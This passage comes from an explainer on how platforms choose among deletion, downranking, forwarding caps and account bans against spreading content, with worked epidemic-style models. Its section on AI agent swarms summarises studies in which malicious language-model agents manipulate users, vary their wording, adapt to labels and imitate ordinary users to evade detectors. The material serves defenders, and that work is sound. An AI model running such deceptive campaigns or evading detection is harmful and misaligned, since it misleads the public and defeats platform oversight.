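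Content that is dying out can look viral if it starts in enough places. Hasegawa and Nemoto (2015), in *Outbreaks in susceptible-infected-removed epidemics with multiple seeds*, studied a network where everyone has six contacts. A single seed can cause a large outbreak only if the infection rate is above 0.25. But if 1% of people are infected at the start, the separate outbreaks join into one connected cluster at a rate of 0.148, when R, the average number of people each new case infects, is only about 0.64. Roughly 3% of people have been infected at that point. Platform staff looking at a map of everyone who shared an item could mistake this for one large cascade and start cutting links, when deleting the seeds would do much more.

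### Using downranking to make content fade

Downranking lowers R both within and between clusters. If it brings R below 1, the content stops filling clusters and starts to fade.

Suppose that the 100 clusters have 10,000 accounts each, that links inside them fall at random, and that 500 seeds have an R of 1.4. If the platform cuts all the bridges, each seed has a 51% chance of taking off, by the formula for the giant component. About 92 clusters have at least one seed that takes off, and 51% of the accounts in those clusters share the content, or about 470,000 accounts in total. Suppose instead that the platform leaves the bridges open but downranks the content enough to halve its views, and that shares fall in proportion. R is then 0.7, and the 500 seeds produce about 1,700 posts. Also removing 90% of the seeds reduces that to about 170.

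This works only if the reduction applies to nearly every variant. If the platform's classifier misses 50 of the 500, those 50 keep an R of 1.4, and with open bridges the content almost certainly reaches the whole platform. A platform can avoid the problem by downranking a broad category, such as all posts by accounts less than a month old or all posts that lead to the same web address, though this also reduces the reach of innocent newcomers. A forwarding cap also avoids the problem because it applies to every message.

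### Simulations of several measures at once

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) compared takedown with milder measures, using a model fitted to 454 bursts of tweets, about 10.5 million in all, on false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election. In the model, the number of tweets in each five-minute interval depends on the story's "virality", which rises with the number of followers of the accounts that have just posted and then decays. The researchers reran every burst in the model 500 times with each measure in place.

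| Measure | Reduction in posts about the stories |
|---|---|
| Delete everything about a story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Delete everything about a story after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Cut a story's virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that reduce sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Prompts that reduce sharing by 20% | 40.3% |
| Ban verified accounts that take part in three stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
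| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

The 10% cut in virality represents a pause in algorithmic promotion, and it works almost as well as deletion after the same delay. Such a small cut has a large effect because the number of posts grows exponentially with virality. If virality has raised posting to 100 times its base rate, a 10% cut lowers it to about 63 times. A platform that reduced views by 10% should not expect a 45% fall in posts.

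The modest combination applies that cut to only 5% of the content after two hours, and deletes a fifth of that content after four. It adds prompts that reduce sharing by 10%, keeps earlier bans in force, and bans verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers after three stories. Pauses and deletions that affect 5% of the content can directly account for at most about 5 of the 53 percentage points, so most of the reduction comes from the prompts and bans, which apply to every story whether or not anybody has checked it. This is the study's most useful finding for content that arrives faster than reviewers can read it.

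The model has no network, so it can't test bridge cutting. It also treats each story as one topic that the platform can find by keyword search, which is much easier than finding a thousand reworded variants. Nobody has tested the combinations on a real platform.

The figures for bans are probably too high as well. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) built a simulated platform that matched 820,000 Italian tweets and retweets about COVID vaccines. They used it to estimate, in two ways, the effect of banning the five accounts that a ranking method had picked as the worst spreaders. They deleted those accounts' later posts from a finished simulation, as most studies of bans do, and they also banned the accounts partway through a simulation and let everyone else carry on.

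With the best ranking method, low-quality content fell by 7.5 percentage points in the first calculation but only 5.9 in the second, a loss of about a fifth of the predicted benefit. The next-best method lost an eighth. Some of the benefit was lost because the remaining users reshared other unreliable sources. The simulation didn't allow new accounts, so it doesn't account for operators who replace banned ones, which would reduce the benefit further.

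### Campaigns run by AI agents

All of these simulations use data from before AI agents could run accounts. Researchers call a coordinated group of such accounts a swarm. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions as they come in, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

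Each of these abilities weakens the platform's position in the 100-cluster model. Agents can post more seeds, and because they can study communities and join them with tailored posts, they can place those seeds evenly instead of at random. Varied wording helps them evade software that looks for copied text or synchronized posting. Human-run campaigns were clumsier. Schroeder and colleagues note that in Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content. If those users were in a few clusters, isolating those clusters would have contained most of the campaign. Isolating a few clusters would do little against a swarm with members in every cluster.

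According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), there is no proof yet that fully autonomous swarms operate at scale, although their components already exist. Simpler versions are in use. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used agents built on open-source Chinese models for every stage of influence campaigns, from opening fake accounts to coordinating messages. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *NYT*, adds that one Israeli firm, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked. A founder said the agents' comments did little to boost engagement and described the project as defensive research. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers it an open question whether they change public opinion.

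*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which 100 malicious agents tried to spread false news among 900 ordinary ones, all driven by language models. When the researchers kept the malicious side's total activity the same, many agents that each acted rarely got more engagement than one that acted constantly. Agents that watched and copied one another also did more harm than agents under a leader.

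Ren and colleagues then tried three defences. Putting a warning on every malicious post halfway through worked best, though no real platform could label every one. Banning agents that a GPT-4 detector flagged worked less well, and warning ordinary users in advance about common falsehoods worked least. After the labels appeared, the malicious agents wrote many more new posts and chose their words more carefully. In the 100-cluster model, these changes correspond to a higher K and a less reliable detector. After seeing others banned, the remaining malicious agents imitated ordinary users, and the detector caught a smaller share of them.

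The detector's accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. A detector that flagged nobody would have scored about 90%, because nine in ten agents were harmless at the start.

Agents also need little help to coordinate. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), 10 agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 simulated users. Telling the agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss strategy and vote on it. They followed and reshared one another more, and their posts became more alike. Platforms can look for the dense web of links and similar reshares that agents leave when they support each other. A swarm that avoided these signs would have to give up some of that support.

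Current detectors may not detect such traces reliably. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated Telegram for testing detectors, cites work in which tools trained on older bots lost accuracy on a botnet run by language models. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) explains that standard tests overstate detectors' accuracy by comparing bots with randomly chosen users, when the hard cases are people who post as often as bots do. The 90% early-catch rate in the 100-cluster model may therefore be too high. If the platform catches only 70% of seeds early and cuts every bridge, 100 seeds reach 26% of clusters instead of 9.5%, and 500 reach 78% instead of 39.4%.

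Ren and colleagues did not test downranking or cutting bridges, so it is unknown how well agents would adapt to them. A larger simulation could test this. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and can trace which posts reached which users, but they have not yet compared defences. Agents might adapt to containment more slowly than to bans, because a drop in views is harder to notice than the loss of an account.

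### Six questions for choosing a strategy

Someone who has to choose can work through the following questions in order.

1. **What kind of harm does the content do?** If the harm lasts as long as any copy survives, the platform should delete every copy it can find, and containment is only a stopgap while it looks. If the harm grows with views, the other questions decide.
2. **What is R inside clusters?** The platform can estimate it from the cascades of known examples. If R is below 1, it should remove seeds or the accounts behind them and leave the bridges alone. If R is above 1, it should first try to lower it with downranking, pauses or a forwarding cap.
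3. **How many seeds are there per cluster?** This matters most if R stays above 1. In the 100-cluster model, keeping the average reach below 10% with all bridges cut requires fewer than about one surviving seed for every ten clusters. At five seeds per cluster, the detector has to catch 98% of them. With the bridges open, the chance that any seed survives anywhere has to be below 10%.
4. **How fast and accurate is detection?** Deletion needs a detector that is both fast and rarely wrong. A detector that is right only 60% of the time is too poor to delete with but may be good enough to delay a post or keep it out of recommendations until somebody has looked at it.
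5. **How good is the map of the network?** Cutting bridges needs reliable clusters and knowledge of most of the links between them. If the platform lacks these, or if its feed shows people posts from strangers anyway, it should choose measures that need no map, such as caps and downranking.
6. **What can the person choosing control?** A company that runs a feed can use every measure described here. An encrypted messaging app can limit forwarding and close accounts but can't read messages. A regulator or a victim can usually only demand removal, even where containment would work better.

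### Sexual deepfakes

For a sexual deepfake of a real person, the first question is enough to choose a strategy. Platforms also have little legal choice, since they must remove clearly illegal content whatever the merits of softer measures, as Truong and colleagues point out.

A search that finds most copies can still leave some online. If a platform has 10 copies and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance that at least one survives is 65%. A second search that also finds 90% of the remaining copies lowers the chance to about 10%, and a third to 1%. The figures for repeated searches assume that each search fails independently of the others. A variant that escapes fingerprint matching once will escape it again, so the second search should use another method, such as comparing faces, with the victim's consent. The platform should also check the other posts of every account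 that uploaded a copy.

Containment is useful in the hours before anyone reviews a complaint. The platform can block forwarding and hide the image from feeds and search as soon as the complaint arrives, because hiding a harmless picture for a few hours does little damage. Cutting bridges would not help, as in the earlier example of an image circulating among a student's classmates.

### A coordinated political campaign

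A political campaign does harm roughly in proportion to its views, so the platform can combine measures. Whether to delete posts or close accounts depends on which are fewer. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) identified 178 coordinated accounts that had retweeted 12 misleading posts 237 times. Closing the 31 accounts that retweeted more than one of the posts would have removed 90 of the retweets, or 38%, while deleting the 12 posts would have removed all 237. When 12 accounts each post hundreds of AI-written variants, closing the accounts is much less work.

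An operator may also hold accounts in reserve. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a network of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which had posted content against AI data centers, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Removing only the 200 would have left almost the whole network in place to replace them.

To find such groups, a platform should judge many posts together. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, combined a detector of AI-written messages with grouping by time, user and topic, and recovered the campaigns planted in test data. As with groups of channels, mistakes on single posts tend to cancel out. Suppose the detector flags 80% of AI-written posts and 10% of human ones. If the platform acts only on groups of 20 posts with at least 10 flagged, it catches more than 99.9% of the AI-written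 groups and wrongly acts on about 7 in a million human-written ones. The real error rate would again be higher, because posts by a human activist group resemble one another, so the detector is likely to make the same mistake on many of them. People may also use AI to express sincere opinions, so a platform needs evidence of common control before it closes accounts.

The platform can start by downranking the suspected accounts as soon as the evidence is strong. This lowers R without revealing to the operator's agents what gave them away. Once it has found most of the group, it can remove all the accounts together. It should cut bridges only if the campaign is still confined to a few clusters. In the EU, it may have to explain the downranking to the accounts' owners, because the exemption for bulk deceptive content covers only commercial material.

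Some campaigns are partly out of a platform's reach. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that worked through false-front journalists and a think tank. The Iranian one planted articles and posted comments in bulk. A platform can remove the comments, but if a real news site publishes a planted article, the people who share it are ordinary readers. Asking the site to withdraw the article is better than punishing those readers.

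### Bulk low-quality video

Each AI cat video does almost no harm, so the platform aims to lower such videos' total share of what people watch. There are a huge number of seeds, R is usually low, and the feed's ranking determines most of who sees the videos. A map of clusters and bridges is therefore of little use, and the realistic choice is between deletion and downranking.

Downranking does better here than the cut in views per post suggests, because it also reduces the number of reposts. Suppose that each video has an R of 0.5, so an average seed leads to two posts, including the seed itself. If the platform cuts the views of each post by 80% and shares fall in proportion, R drops to 0.1 and the average seed leads to 1.1 posts. Total views fall by 89%, the same as if the platform had deleted 89% of the videos. Downranking also lets creators whose work the detector misjudges keep their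 videos and show them to followers, which affects a great many people if 5% of the platform's decisions are wrong.

Deleting accounts makes sense for the operators of large spam networks, where the evidence of common control is strong and each removal prevents thousands of future uploads. Platforms can also stop paying for views. Schroeder and colleagues recommend denying revenue to content that malicious swarms spread, and the same rule would suit spam channels, whose operators mostly post for money. For a low-quality video from a single ordinary account, ranking it lower in the feed is enough.
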